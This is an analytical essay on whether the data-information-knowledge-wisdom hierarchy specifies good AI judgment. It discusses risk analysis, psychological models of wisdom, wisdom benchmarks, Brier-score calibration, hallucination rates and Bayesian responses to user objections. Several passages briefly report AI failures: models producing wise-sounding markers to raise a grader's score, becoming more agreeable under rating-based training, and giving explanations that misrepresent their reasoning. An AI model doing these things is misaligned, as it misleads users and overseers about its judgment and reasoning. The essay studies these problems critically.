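An insurer that counts only its own costs should reject the claim, while one that also counts the patient's costs should ask for the record. Both have minimised their expected loss correctly, but the calculation doesn't determine whose losses to include. This is why Eduardo denies that wisdom is the same as maximising expected utility. Wisdom also requires people to examine the goals, values and consequences behind the numbers.

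A defender of expected utility could reply that the last column has the right losses and a wise insurer would minimise those. That may well be true, but then most of the wisdom lies in finding the right losses, and the formula doesn't help with that.

Eduardo uses a similar point to explain a disagreement among textbooks. Christopher Bishop and David MacKay describe the decision step as trivial or nearly trivial, while Andrew Gelman and colleagues consider it more complicated than inference. Both views can be right, because computing the best action is easy once somebody has set the costs and benefits, but setting them is hard.

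Appraisal can change the decision too. If the clinic has no contract and the probability of overbilling is 9%, even an insurer that counts only its own costs has a higher expected loss from rejecting the claim ($91) than from paying it ($74). Asking for the record is now the cheapest option. A selfish insurer would treat this patient better with a well-checked model than with a poor one, though partly by luck.

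### Understanding as critical appraisal

Eduardo restores understanding, the level that most later versions drop, because the four-level hierarchy has no place for evaluating models and claims. Ackoff defined understanding as the content of explanations, but Eduardo defines it as "critical and explanatory appraisal", which combines the abilities to evaluate and to explain, and these don't always go together.

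An auditor could look up 200 past flags, find that specialists confirmed 100 of them, and conclude that the flag is right half the time without knowing why. A surgeon might be able to explain why the procedure sometimes costs three times as much but not know how often the flag is right. The explanation helps when conditions change. If the insurer signs a new price agreement, the auditor's 50% may no longer apply, and someone who knows why prices vary is more likely to anticipate this. Developers would do better to test separately whether a system can estimate how often a flag is right and whether it can explain why prices vary.

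Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Eduardo doesn't need to settle that, because making a prediction and checking it are different tasks either way.

The distinction is useful in practice when one system both generates an answer and appraises it. Eduardo recommends keeping the two steps separate. If the agent has misread the invoice and somebody asks whether it is sure, it may reason again from the same wrong figure. Comparing the figure with the scanned image is a better check because it can expose the error. A second model may also help, though less if it tends to misread the same kind of document.

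### What risk analysts already had

More than a decade earlier, the risk researcher Terje Aven had applied the hierarchy's terms to the tasks of risk assessment. In Aven (2013), *A conceptual framework for linking risk and the elements of the … (DIKW) hierarchy*, data are the input to an assessment and information is the resulting description of the risk. Knowledge is understanding that description and, for analysts, also knowing how to do the assessment. Wisdom is the decision maker's ability to use the results in the right way and the analyst's ability to present them in the right way.

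Dividing wisdom between two people is a helpful idea. An analyst who reports "51%, but only for clinics with a contract" has done something wise before the insurer decides anything. But the phrase "in the right way" is no more specific than Ackoff's "doing the right things".

A model that doesn't use the hierarchy's vocabulary is more precise. *Is Risk Analysis Scientific?* (Hansson and Aven, 2014) divides the use of science in risk decisions into five elements: evidence, a knowledge base, a broad risk evaluation, a review by the decision maker, and the decision. It also classifies the elements by whether experts or decision makers handle them, and by whether they are based on facts or values. *Risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2016) says that values are supposed to stay out of the evidence and the knowledge base, but come in when experts evaluate the risk.

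In Aven's example, engineers have tested a product thoroughly but still can't rule out a rare failure 25 years from now. Deciding to disregard that possibility involves values, but it also takes a deep grasp of the evidence, so laypeople can't make the decision. Aven therefore separates the evidence needed to accept a scientific claim from the evidence needed to make a particular decision.

This makes the boundary between appraisal and judgment less clear than it appears in Eduardo's table. A flag that is right 51% of the time is reliable enough to justify asking for a record, but not accusing a clinic of fraud. We can't fully answer whether the flag is reliable without knowing what it is for. The insurer can still measure how often the flag is right and then decide which uses that figure supports.

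Risk analysts also have a better-developed way to report an appraisal. Suppose two claims have the same expected loss and the same 51% chance of being overbilled, but one estimate rests on 10,000 similar claims and the other on a specialist's guess about a new procedure. Aven describes how analysts report each probability with a judgment of how strong the knowledge behind it is. The criteria include how well the analysts have justified their assumptions, how much relevant data they have, whether experts agree and how well they understand the phenomenon. Assessors could turn those criteria into a scoring guide more easily than they could the word "understanding".

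An expert group led by Aven gave similar advice in *Risk Analysis: Fundamental Principles*, published by the Society for Risk Analysis (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2018). The group holds that how much risk to accept "depends on how values are weighted". It wants broader judgments and the involvement of the people affected to supplement cost-benefit calculations. So risk analysts had also rejected the idea that a formula could make the whole decision.

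Statisticians had their own version of the separation. Eduardo searched twelve books on Bayesian methods and related subjects and found that they generally separate decisions from inference. Bishop, for example, divides problems into an inference stage and a decision stage. Some of the books also cover model checking in detail. The word "wisdom" appears only twice across the twelve books, both times in its everyday sense, and the DIKW hierarchy never appears.

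Eduardo acknowledges that the framework introduces no new methods and that each of its elements has a precedent, and claims originality only for combining them. The comparison with earlier work covers Aven's 2013 paper but omits Hansson and Aven's model, which is the closer match.

### Managers and their AI systems

Eduardo doesn't test the framework on people or machines. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis (2025), in *Dancing with the algorithm*, did collect evidence for a related one. They divide managers' decisions into four phases and match each phase to a level of the hierarchy:

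- frame the problem (data)
- evaluate the options (information)
- commit to a choice (knowledge)
- enact it (wisdom)

The phases form a loop, so what managers learn from carrying out a decision affects what they record next time.

Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis invited 1,256 top managers at large Italian companies to take part and received 122 usable replies, just under 10%. The managers answered ten open questions by themselves and returned their answers by email, though the researchers call these interviews. Two focus groups, one of five academics and one of five senior managers, then discussed the findings. The researchers divided the replies into 1,262 excerpts and gave each a phase and a level.

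The phase and level matched for 946 excerpts, or 75%, compared with about 25% expected if the two were unrelated. But the coding rules use many of the same cues for both labels, so the coders could have found a strong match even if managers don't think in these levels. For example, mentions of dashboards and scorecards point to both the evaluation phase and the information level, and mentions of decision memos point to both the commitment phase and the knowledge level.

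We also don't know how reliably the coders assigned the levels. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 between two coders for the basic descriptive codes (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but no separate figure for the levels. They also assign one manager's remark, "It executes well, but we audit the process constantly", to data in one passage and to wisdom in another, although their rules allow only one level per excerpt.

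They conclude that wisdom should remain a distinctly human achievement. Their study couldn't have supported the opposite conclusion, because it covered only AI that assists managers and defined the wisdom level partly as judgment that people can't delegate. The managers' replies, such as "AI advises, we decide", are better evidence of how managers want to divide the work.

The paper's most practical proposal is to record the reasons for overrides. Suppose a reviewer at the insurer overrules the agent because the clinic has no contract. The reviewer logs the reason in a standard form, and the case becomes a labelled example for the next version of the system. This would give developers training data, which most versions of the hierarchy don't provide. But it would also teach the system the reviewers' mistakes, so somebody would still have to decide which overrides were wise.

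### What the old names add

If the functions settled what the five names mean, we would expect these frameworks to put each task under the same name. Below, we apply their definitions to the $1,200 claim.

| Task | Eduardo | Aven (2013) | Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 51% chance of overbilling | Knowledge | Information | Information |
| Check how far to trust the estimate | Understanding | Knowledge | Information |
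| Choose to ask for the record | Wisdom | Wisdom | Knowledge |

The three frameworks don't agree on a name for any of these tasks, though an insurance clerk could easily tell the tasks apart. Switching to functions has solved much of the sorting problem, but through the descriptions of the tasks rather than their names.

Eduardo argues that the names make statistical tools easier to follow for engineers and decision makers who don't use Bayesian language. This is plausible, since "wisdom" is a friendlier term than "decision analysis", but plain questions are friendlier still and mislead less. In ordinary English, calling something knowledge implies that it is true or at least well supported, so Eduardo has to warn that a prediction isn't automatically "warranted Knowledge". A clerk who sees the 51% under the heading "Knowledge" might not ask where it came from.

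The vocabulary is more useful for classifying what people bring to an analysis. Eduardo points out that a sentence like "The model incorporates prior knowledge from experts" could mean that experts supplied probabilities, chose the model's structure, or helped design the study. The paper therefore distinguishes five kinds of prior context, one for each function. For the insurer, these might be last year's claims, notes on how staff recorded them, a pricing model, a list of documents that the extraction program tends to misread, and a policy against automatic rejection.

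Listing these separately would help the insurer notice that the policy is a choice and not evidence about clinics. It would also help prevent analysts from using last year's claims to set the 2% prior and then counting the same claims again as new evidence. But headings such as "past records", "known faults" and "policy" would work just as well as "Prior Data", "Prior Understanding" and "Prior Wisdom".

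### Whose wisdom?

In the insurance example, Eduardo applies "wisdom" to "decision policy and oversight" and explicitly not to the software agent. This is sensible for an insurer, and parts of it are easy to specify. Two auditors could check the logs and agree on whether the agent ever rejected a claim without permission. Developers could test for this before release, without knowing how any particular claim would turn out.

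But limits on authority don't specify good judgment within those limits. The agent still has to decide which cases to send to a specialist, because sending all of them saves nobody any work and sending none leaves its errors unchecked. Asking a frightened patient for another document also takes some tact, and the agent could do it badly without breaking any rule about permissions.

The gap is wider for the hospital assistant. An insurer can have a reviewer check the agent's recommendation before it reaches the patient, but the daughter was reading the assistant's replies aloud as they arrived. Her father would have heard the survival figure before any reviewer could remove it.

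## Does the hierarchy say what good judgment in context consists of?

The hospital assistant went wrong because it misread the situation. Writers on the hierarchy constantly refer to context, but they usually mean the context that gives a record its meaning and so turns data into information, rather than the situation in which someone responds. For example, a number in a medical table becomes information once we learn that it is the median survival, in months, of patients whose pancreatic cancer has spread. The assistant had all of that context when it gave its bad reply.

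It didn't recognize which facts about the conversation should govern its answer. Psychologists who study wisdom call roughly this kind of knowledge "contextualism", which *Wisdom affinity in the general population* describes as knowledge about "the temporal and situational character of problems". *Intelligence and Moral Development* breaks Aristotle's concept of practical wisdom into noticing the ethically relevant features of a situation, thinking of several possible responses, and successfully following the best one.

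One fact can be context in both senses. How far the father's cancer has spread determines which survival figure applies, and it is also a reason to be careful about mentioning that figure. An assistant could look up the right figure without seeing that reason. In the hierarchy, the context that fixes a figure's meaning belongs to the step from data to information. The only place for the context that should guide an action is Ackoff's top level, the content of evaluations.

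### Replacing the hierarchy with situated judgment

Partly for this reason, Rementeria Piñones (2026), in *Horizontes críticos desde la bibliotecología*, wants librarians to replace the hierarchy with frameworks that treat uncertainty, situated judgment and several ways of knowing as legitimate. The argument comes from critical librarianship, which examines whose knowledge libraries recognise and whose they leave out. Rementeria Piñones objects that the hierarchy assumes a single route to wisdom and so hides knowledge that is local, emotional or shared within a community, especially in the global south. For example, a villager who has watched a well for forty years may know when it will run dry, even though no weather station has recorded it.

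The proposed replacement has nine phases, which need not occur in order. It keeps Ackoff's five categories and adds radical ignorance, illumination (recognising a limit), tragic judgment (deciding without guarantees and taking responsibility) and an "epistemic void" that no system can represent. Rementeria Piñones applies the phases to a false news story about a miracle cancer treatment. A platform labels the story as trending, which is information, and learns that such stories attract attention, which is knowledge. Doctors respond with ethical judgment and clear communication, which is wisdom. The decision to report the story and educate the public, with no guarantee of success, is tragic judgment.

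But the doctors had no guarantee of success either, so two assessors could easily disagree about which of these responses was wise and which was tragic. The evidence for the nine phases is also thin. Rementeria Piñones derived them from personal reflection on the flowering of the Atacama desert and from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and then used Copilot's feedback to validate them. The argument is a good reason to ask the villagers what they know, but it doesn't describe how good situated judgment differs from bad.

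### Wisdom as a way of handling intractable problems

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by psychologists and computer scientists, gives a more detailed account. It treats wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning problems that analytic techniques such as optimisation can't handle. A problem can be intractable for several reasons, which we illustrate with our own examples.

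| Type of problem | What makes it intractable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake don't fit on one scale | A village's washing water against a season's fruit |
| Transformative | The outcome may change what the person wants | Whether to have a first child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | How a new technology will change a town in fifty years |
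| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start change the result | The weather on a given day next month |
| Nonstationary | The underlying process keeps changing | The level of the well as the climate warms |
| Out of distribution | The situation is far beyond past experience | A combination of symptoms the doctor has never seen |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take too much computing | The perfect opening move in chess |

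The pneumonia patient's choice doesn't belong in this table. Once the patient had rated a relapse, one multiplication settled it.

People handle intractable problems with strategies that deal with the problem itself, which Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies. These include heuristics (rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case"), narrative thinking (using causes and analogies to work out how events might unfold), and formal procedures such as risk scores. We have too many of these strategies, and they conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sensible advice, but a person can't tell from either one when to follow the other.

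Wisdom therefore also requires managing these strategies, which involves three control processes:

- seeking the inputs that a strategy needs
- resolving conflicts between strategies
- monitoring outcomes, to catch a strategy that is producing nonsense

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She needs his information as an input, but she also faces a conflict between "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts". They illustrate monitoring with a mother who tells her quarrelling children to compromise. She would question her usual advice if one child was taking advantage of the other.

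Six metacognitive strategies, so called because they are ways of managing one's own thinking, help with these processes. Daphne uses four of them.

| Strategy | What it involves | Daphne's case |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing what one does and doesn't know | She recognises that she doesn't understand the symptoms |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on other points of view | She asks her colleague |
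| Context adaptability | Seeing how a situation resembles others and how it differs | She considers whether this patient is too unusual for his expertise to apply |
| Epistemic deference | Being willing to accept other people's expertise | She adopts his view |
| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways events could unfold | Not used, though she could plan for his being wrong |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising and integrating conflicting interests | Not used, though the patient and the family might want different things |

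The example is a little too easy because we already know the colleague is better informed. If he were confident and mistaken, Daphne could go through the same four steps and give the wrong treatment.

Some invented figures illustrate the difficulty. Suppose 80% of Daphne's patients are ordinary cases, which she diagnoses correctly 90% of the time, and the other 20% are unusual cases, which she diagnoses correctly only 50% of the time. Her colleague is right 70% of the time in both kinds of case. Daphne gets 82% of diagnoses right if she never defers to her colleague, 70% if she always defers, and 86% if she defers only in the unusual cases.

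So deference helps only if Daphne can tell which cases are unusual. A doctor who deferred every time would look humble but do worse than one who never deferred. Developers who rewarded an assistant for every display of deference could train it to make the same mistake.

### The bedside and the well again

Even so, the six strategies are more helpful than "do the right thing". They raise questions that the assistant in the hospital room should have considered. Does it know whether the father wants to hear the outlook? Who else will hear the reply? How does this conversation differ from one with a patient who is alone and has asked how long he has? An assistant that considered these questions would be more likely to give the better reply, so the account helps to distinguish between two replies based on the same facts.

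It helps less with the well. Viewpoint balancing requires the grower to take the village's interests into account, and perspective seeking suggests asking the villagers about them. But two growers could do both conscientiously and still take very different amounts of water.

### Where the six strategies come from

Johnson and colleagues build on several psychological models of wisdom. The Berlin Wisdom Model defines wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life, including knowledge of human nature and sensitivity to context, uncertainty and the variety of people's values. Robert Sternberg's balance theory is about using knowledge and skill for the common good by balancing one's own interests with those of other people and society, over the short and long term. According to *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving*, the MORE Life Experience Model holds that people gain wisdom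 from life's challenges if they have certain resources, such as openness to new perspectives and the ability to manage uncertainty.

Across these models, Johnson and colleagues find a common set of skills, which they call perspectival metacognition. It consists of sensitivity to context, intellectual humility, balancing interests and integrating perspectives. They distinguish it from the metacognition used to check one's memory or arithmetic, where there is a right answer.

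That distinction matters for their claim that AI systems are weak at it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found growing evidence that leading models released since early 2024 can assess their own confidence and act on it. But the study tested them on factual and reasoning questions with correct answers. A model could be very good at detecting when it has misremembered a date and still not consider its audience.

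Psychologists can measure wise reasoning in people, though not very precisely. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* used the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, whose 21 items cover five dimensions, including other people's perspectives, the limits of one's knowledge and the search for compromise. The scale's developers found correlations of between 0.19 and 0.39 with other measures of wisdom. Even at 0.39, one measure accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. An AI developer who used a human wisdom test would need to choose it carefully, since another test might rank the same systems quite differently.

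### Testing and training for wisdom

Johnson and colleagues suggest starting from the tasks psychologists use with people. A tester would give the system a detailed dilemma, and experts or other raters would score its reflections against criteria set in advance. Other models could do the scoring if their results matched those of the human raters. Some dilemmas should concern choices AI agents will face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

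The dilemmas also need to be new to the model. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models routinely recognised famous cases such as the trolley problem and summarised the standard controversies before choosing. Such summaries are poor evidence that a model could reach a sound judgment from unfamiliar facts.

The main problem in training is that developers usually reward a model's output, which can please a judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues propose training a model first to choose the right strategy, for example by recognising when to be humble, and then to carry it out. Alternatively, developers could have the model state its strategy along with its answer and reward only the right combination of the two, which would give them something definite to train on. However, the stated strategy may not be the one that produced the answer.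 Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations can misrepresent their reasoning.

### A score of 90 for practical wisdom

Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) scored models on practical wisdom in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*. They gave models from nine families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, seven everyday dilemmas with five possible responses each, and had each model rank the responses from most to least ethically preferable. In one dilemma, a student misses a deadline because of unusual circumstances, and the responses range from refusing an extension to allowing maximum flexibility.

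Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos compare this ranking with a reference order, which runs from the response that best expresses practical wisdom to the one that expresses it least. They kept a reference order only if more than 100 online respondents had assessed it and at least 95% had confirmed it. In each ranking, the top response gets 5 points, the next gets 4, and so on down to 1. Multiplying each response's two scores and adding up the products gives the alignment *A*, which is 55 if the rankings are identical and 35 if one is the reverse of the other. The final score is

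*S* = 100 × (*A* − 35)/20.

Swapping two neighbouring responses lowers *S* by 5 points, and a random ranking scores 50 on average. The models averaged 90.4 for practical wisdom, equivalent to about two such swaps per dilemma. This was their highest average among the study's five virtues, and the lowest was 76.9, for temperance. Qwen scored highest on practical wisdom (93.4) and Llama lowest (87.4), but the margin of error on each score could be more than 4 points, so the order of the models means little.

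The high average is less impressive than it looks. Respondents saw a proposed order and only had to confirm or correct it, which Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge may have made agreement more likely. More importantly, each dilemma includes a description of what is at stake and a list of possible responses. A model could score 100 on these dilemmas and still give the survival figure in the hospital case, where the assistant had to notice for itself that the father was listening and then think of something better to say.

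### Sounding wise

If graders read free-form answers instead, they may reward answers that sound wise. For example, *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) describes a program that searches transcripts of people's answers for verbal markers of wisdom and converts them into a score using 21 rules. A language model trained to raise that score could learn to produce the markers without learning good judgment.

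Self-descriptions are also an unreliable guide to judgment. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared language models with human experts in the assessment of neurodevelopmental disorders. The models averaged 41.43 on an intellectual humility scale and the experts 29.03, but the models' judgments were no more coherent. Experts who reported more humility were no more consistent between their ratings of how well a person functioned and their decisions about that person's disability benefits.

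*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) shows that a good impression can depend very little on the advice itself. Participants discussed a donation with a human or an AI adviser, and rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The AI advisers shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, but when advisers recommended an amount, the averages were almost the same, £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from the humans. Final donations didn't differ between the two groups either, or from those of people who had no adviser. Participants also rated advisers as less manipulative the more the advisers agreed with them, so training an AI on ratings like these might make it more agreeable without improving its judgment.

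Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, designed a test with this problem in mind. Raters score each response from 0 to 4 on seven criteria, including whether it fits the circumstances, takes account of the people affected, and weighs benefit against harm. A response that mentions a consideration without letting it affect the decision earns only 1 on that criterion, and 3 is the minimum for an adequate response. If the hospital assistant wrote "I realise your father may not want to hear this" and then gave the survival figure, its response would earn a 1 for taking account of the father. A reply that described the treatment and offered to discuss the outlook later could earn a 3 without any such remark.

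Before the test, a panel of specialists, ethical or institutional reviewers and representatives of the people affected decides which actions are acceptable in each scenario. If reasonable ethical assumptions lead to different verdicts, Piran keeps a separate answer key and reports a separate score for each set of assumptions. Later events can't make a justified decision count as a bad one. Two further measures track whether a system changes its advice when it should and whether it otherwise keeps its advice the same.

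The overall score is the lowest of the nine components, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. In Piran's hypothetical example, a system with components between 0.75 and 0.90 scores 75, although its components average 84. This seems right for the hospital assistant, since an excellent account of the treatment shouldn't make up for ignoring the father.

This comes much closer to a specification than anything in the hierarchy, mainly because the panel supplies the standard for evaluations that Ackoff left out. But Piran hasn't yet validated the test. An exploratory study used an earlier scoring guide and had no agreed answer keys. Physicians and AI researchers completed 71 evaluation records of how six chatbots handled five medical scenarios. Their lowest average rating, 2.70 out of 4, was for the chatbots' attention to long-term consequences. Piran doesn't treat these results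 as a ranking of the chatbots. The full trial would need up to 1.24 million individual ratings, and we don't yet know whether independent raters would agree closely enough.

### Wise strategies in place of fixed values

Piran's panel has to make value judgments for every scenario. Johnson and colleagues hope to avoid some of these judgments by aligning AI with good strategies for reasoning instead of a fixed set of "right" values. People disagree about values, and today's values may be mistaken, so building them into AI could hold back moral progress. They also want institutions such as governments and markets to guide AI systems, as they already guide people with conflicting interests.

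But choosing a strategy also involves values. One strategy Johnson and colleagues suggest is a bias towards inaction, in which a system refrains from an action if it risks harm according to any of several conflicting norms. At the well, pumping risks harm to the village, while leaving the pump off risks the grower's income. A bias towards inaction would favour the village. That may be right, but putting the village before the grower would need a justification other than the bias itself.

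Still, people who disagree about values can often agree on a strategy, which helps anyone who has to write a specification. The grower and the villagers may never agree on how much a season's fruit is worth, but they could probably agree that the grower should speak to them before opening the valve.

A more serious objection is that these strategies can serve bad ends. Another of Johnson and colleagues' examples of wisdom is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his client has lost the election and works out what might have caused the loss. This technique would help a corrupt candidate as much as an honest one. A swindler also needs to see things from the victim's point of view and know which stories suit which people.

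Johnson and colleagues leave open whether people could misuse wise AI. They point to evidence that people with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good, and hope the same might be true of AI. But one explanation they consider is that concern for others benefits people who deal with the same partners repeatedly or have reputations to protect. An AI agent that deals with a stranger once, without a lasting identity, might have neither incentive.

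Madhusudhan Pathak goes further in an essay on artificial wisdom and claims that a truly wise AI would naturally align its ultimate goals with human well-being. We could make this true by definition if we called a system wise only when its goals are good. Developers would then have to give the system good goals before they could call it wise, which is the problem they started with.

### What developers ask for

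The AI company Anthropic combines goals and judgment in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. It defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply them skilfully in real situations. A skilful swindler wouldn't meet this definition, because it includes care.

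This definition doesn't depend on data, information or knowledge, or on ranking wisdom above them. Anthropic uses words like "wisdom" for a different reason. It expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, because human writing plays such a large part in its training. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, relies more on ranking instructions by who gave them. But in the 2025 versions, OpenAI also asks a model to consider an instruction's intent and context, not only its literal wording, and this doesn't require the data to wisdom hierarchy either.

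Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It thinks rules make most sense when errors would be very costly, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the system. The hospital case shows why a developer might accept the loss of evaluability. If the rule were never to mention survival times, two assessors could easily check whether a reply followed it, and the rule would have prevented the bad reply at the bedside. But it would also have left the daughter without an answer when she wrote again, alone, and asked directly.

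## Does the hierarchy say when a conviction is well grounded?

When the daughter writes again and asks directly about the outlook, a good assistant gives her the survival figure. If she then insists that it must be wrong, whether the assistant stands by it should depend on what supports the figure, which philosophers call its justification.

### True by luck

The traditional analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, defines knowledge as justified true belief. The justification condition rules out luck. Suppose two assistants give the daughter the same correct figure. The first took it from a cancer registry after checking that the entry matched her father's type and stage of cancer. The second guessed a number of months that sounded about right. On this analysis, only the first assistant knows the figure.

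Some philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, also recognise a weaker kind of knowledge that doesn't require justification. As Frické explains, weak knowledge is true belief, so by this standard the guessing assistant knows the figure too. Frické suggests that information in the hierarchy is weak knowledge that somebody has recorded. This makes sense for a library, because a correct figure is useful to readers whatever reasons somebody had for recording it. Weak knowledge isn't enough for an assistant that has to answer an objection, because an assistant that guessed has nothing to check the objection against.

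A conviction can also be well grounded but false. The registry might contain a misprint that no reader could detect, and an assistant that relied on it would still have acted reasonably. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) applies the same standard to changes of mind. It judges a model's revision by the support available at the time, because "credible evidence can point to the wrong answer" and an unsupported claim can happen to be true.

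### Levels without reasons

Ackoff's hierarchy sorts contents by kind, regardless of what supports them. Its "knowledge" level is know-how, the content of instructions, and despite its name it doesn't require justification. "Irrigate above 32°C" belongs at that level whether the grower learned it from ten years of trials or from someone who sells pumps. Likewise, an explanation belongs to the "understanding" level even if it is a bad one.

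Beliefs at higher levels aren't better supported either. The station's reading of 35°C is about as secure as anything the grower believes, while an evaluation from the top of the pyramid, such as "the village can manage without the water", may be a hunch. A developer who treated the pyramid as a scale of reliability would often put more trust in the less secure belief.

We could try to repair the hierarchy by requiring information to be true and knowledge to be true and justified. Frické doesn't propose this, but it would at least make an item's level depend on its support. We would still need to know which reasons count and how much. Some revised versions add a level for evidence or, like Eduardo's, treat understanding as critical appraisal. These versions include a stage where reasons could be weighed, but they don't explain how to weigh them.

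Frické comes closer in his own discussion of wisdom, where he writes that a wise person has to understand the epistemic status of what they know, meaning how secure it is. Ackoff's definition of wisdom includes no such requirement. We can turn it into three things to test:

- calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right
- firmness when somebody presses without giving new reasons
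- revision when somebody gives good reasons

A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, an assistant might be right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, but abandon any of them as soon as someone asks "Are you sure?"

### Ninety percent sure and seven right

Suppose the assistant answers ten medical questions, states 90% confidence in each answer, and gets seven right. The usual way to score this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For *n* answers it is

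*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated confidence in an answer, and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

Each right answer here adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.5, so the Brier score is 0.25. If the assistant had stated 70% each time, the total would have been 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.1, for a score of 0.21. Stating 50% each time would also have scored 0.25, so the assistant's overconfident estimates scored the same as claiming to have no idea.

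When seven in ten answers are right and the assistant states the same confidence *p* in all of them, the score works out as

*B* = (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when the assistant states 70%. The remaining 0.21 arises because the assistant didn't know which seven answers were right. Suppose another assistant is certain of five answers, all of them right, and states 40% for the other five, of which two are right. It also gets seven right and is just as well calibrated, but it scores 0.12. A doctor would find the second assistant much more useful, because its confidence levels show which answers to check.

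Ten answers are too few to prove overconfidence. An assistant that really is right 90% of the time would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time. A developer would need hundreds of answers, preferably grouped by subject, since an assistant could be overconfident about cancer and too hesitant about sprained ankles.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the assistant's real chance of being right is 70%, it gets its best expected score by stating 70%. The Brier score is therefore suitable for training as well as testing, unlike a plain count of right answers.

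### Guessing instead of declining

Counting only right answers rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced its AA-Omniscience test partly for this reason. The test's main index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives none when the model declines to answer, then converts the result to a scale from −100 to 100. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average before that conversion, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half.

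The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which its page on *AA-Omniscience* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. This roughly measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The latest figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

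| Model | Reasoning effort | Date of report | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 28 October 2026 | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the index, which together with its hallucination rate implies that out of 100 questions it got about 65 right and 17 wrong, and left 17 without a full answer. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong, and left 37 without a full answer. Opus got more questions right, but when it gave a full answer it was correct about 79% of the time, compared with 93% for Carbon.

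By these figures, Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Opus might be preferable for a quiz, but a confident error could easily harm a family deciding about treatment more than a right answer would help them.

Knowing more hasn't reliably made models guess less. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in November despite scoring higher on Artificial Analysis's overall intelligence index. Earlier in the autumn, the rate on an older set of questions had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company revised the questions in October, so the older figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

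A low rate doesn't prove good judgment either. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and in September a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the older set, 1%. The rate also doesn't depend on a model's stated confidence, so it can't replace the Brier score. But it does measure how often a model invents a figure when the honest reply is "I don't know", and that failure matters in patient care.

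### What an objection is worth

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of an answer and a user replies, "I think that's wrong." By Bayes' theorem, how much its confidence should fall depends on how often users object to right answers and how often they object to wrong ones.

The calculation is easiest in odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is right. The new odds are

old odds × (chance of an objection if the answer is right) / (chance of an objection if it is wrong).

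If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, the fraction is 1 and the assistant should stay 90% sure. If they object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the fraction is 1/3. The odds fall to 3 to 1, so the assistant should now be 75% sure. Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 such answers, users object to 18 of the 90 right ones and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so 18 of the 24 objections, or 75%, are to right answers.

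Even these fairly perceptive users are wrong three times out of four when they object, because the assistant gives far more right answers than wrong ones. The assistant should take the objection seriously, perhaps by checking its source again, but still treat its answer as probably right.

It is also evidence when users don't object. These users let 80% of right answers pass and only 40% of wrong ones, so if nobody objects, the odds that the answer is right double to 18 to 1, and the assistant can be about 95% sure of it. An assistant that lowers its confidence after objections but never raises it when there are none will end up too doubtful overall.

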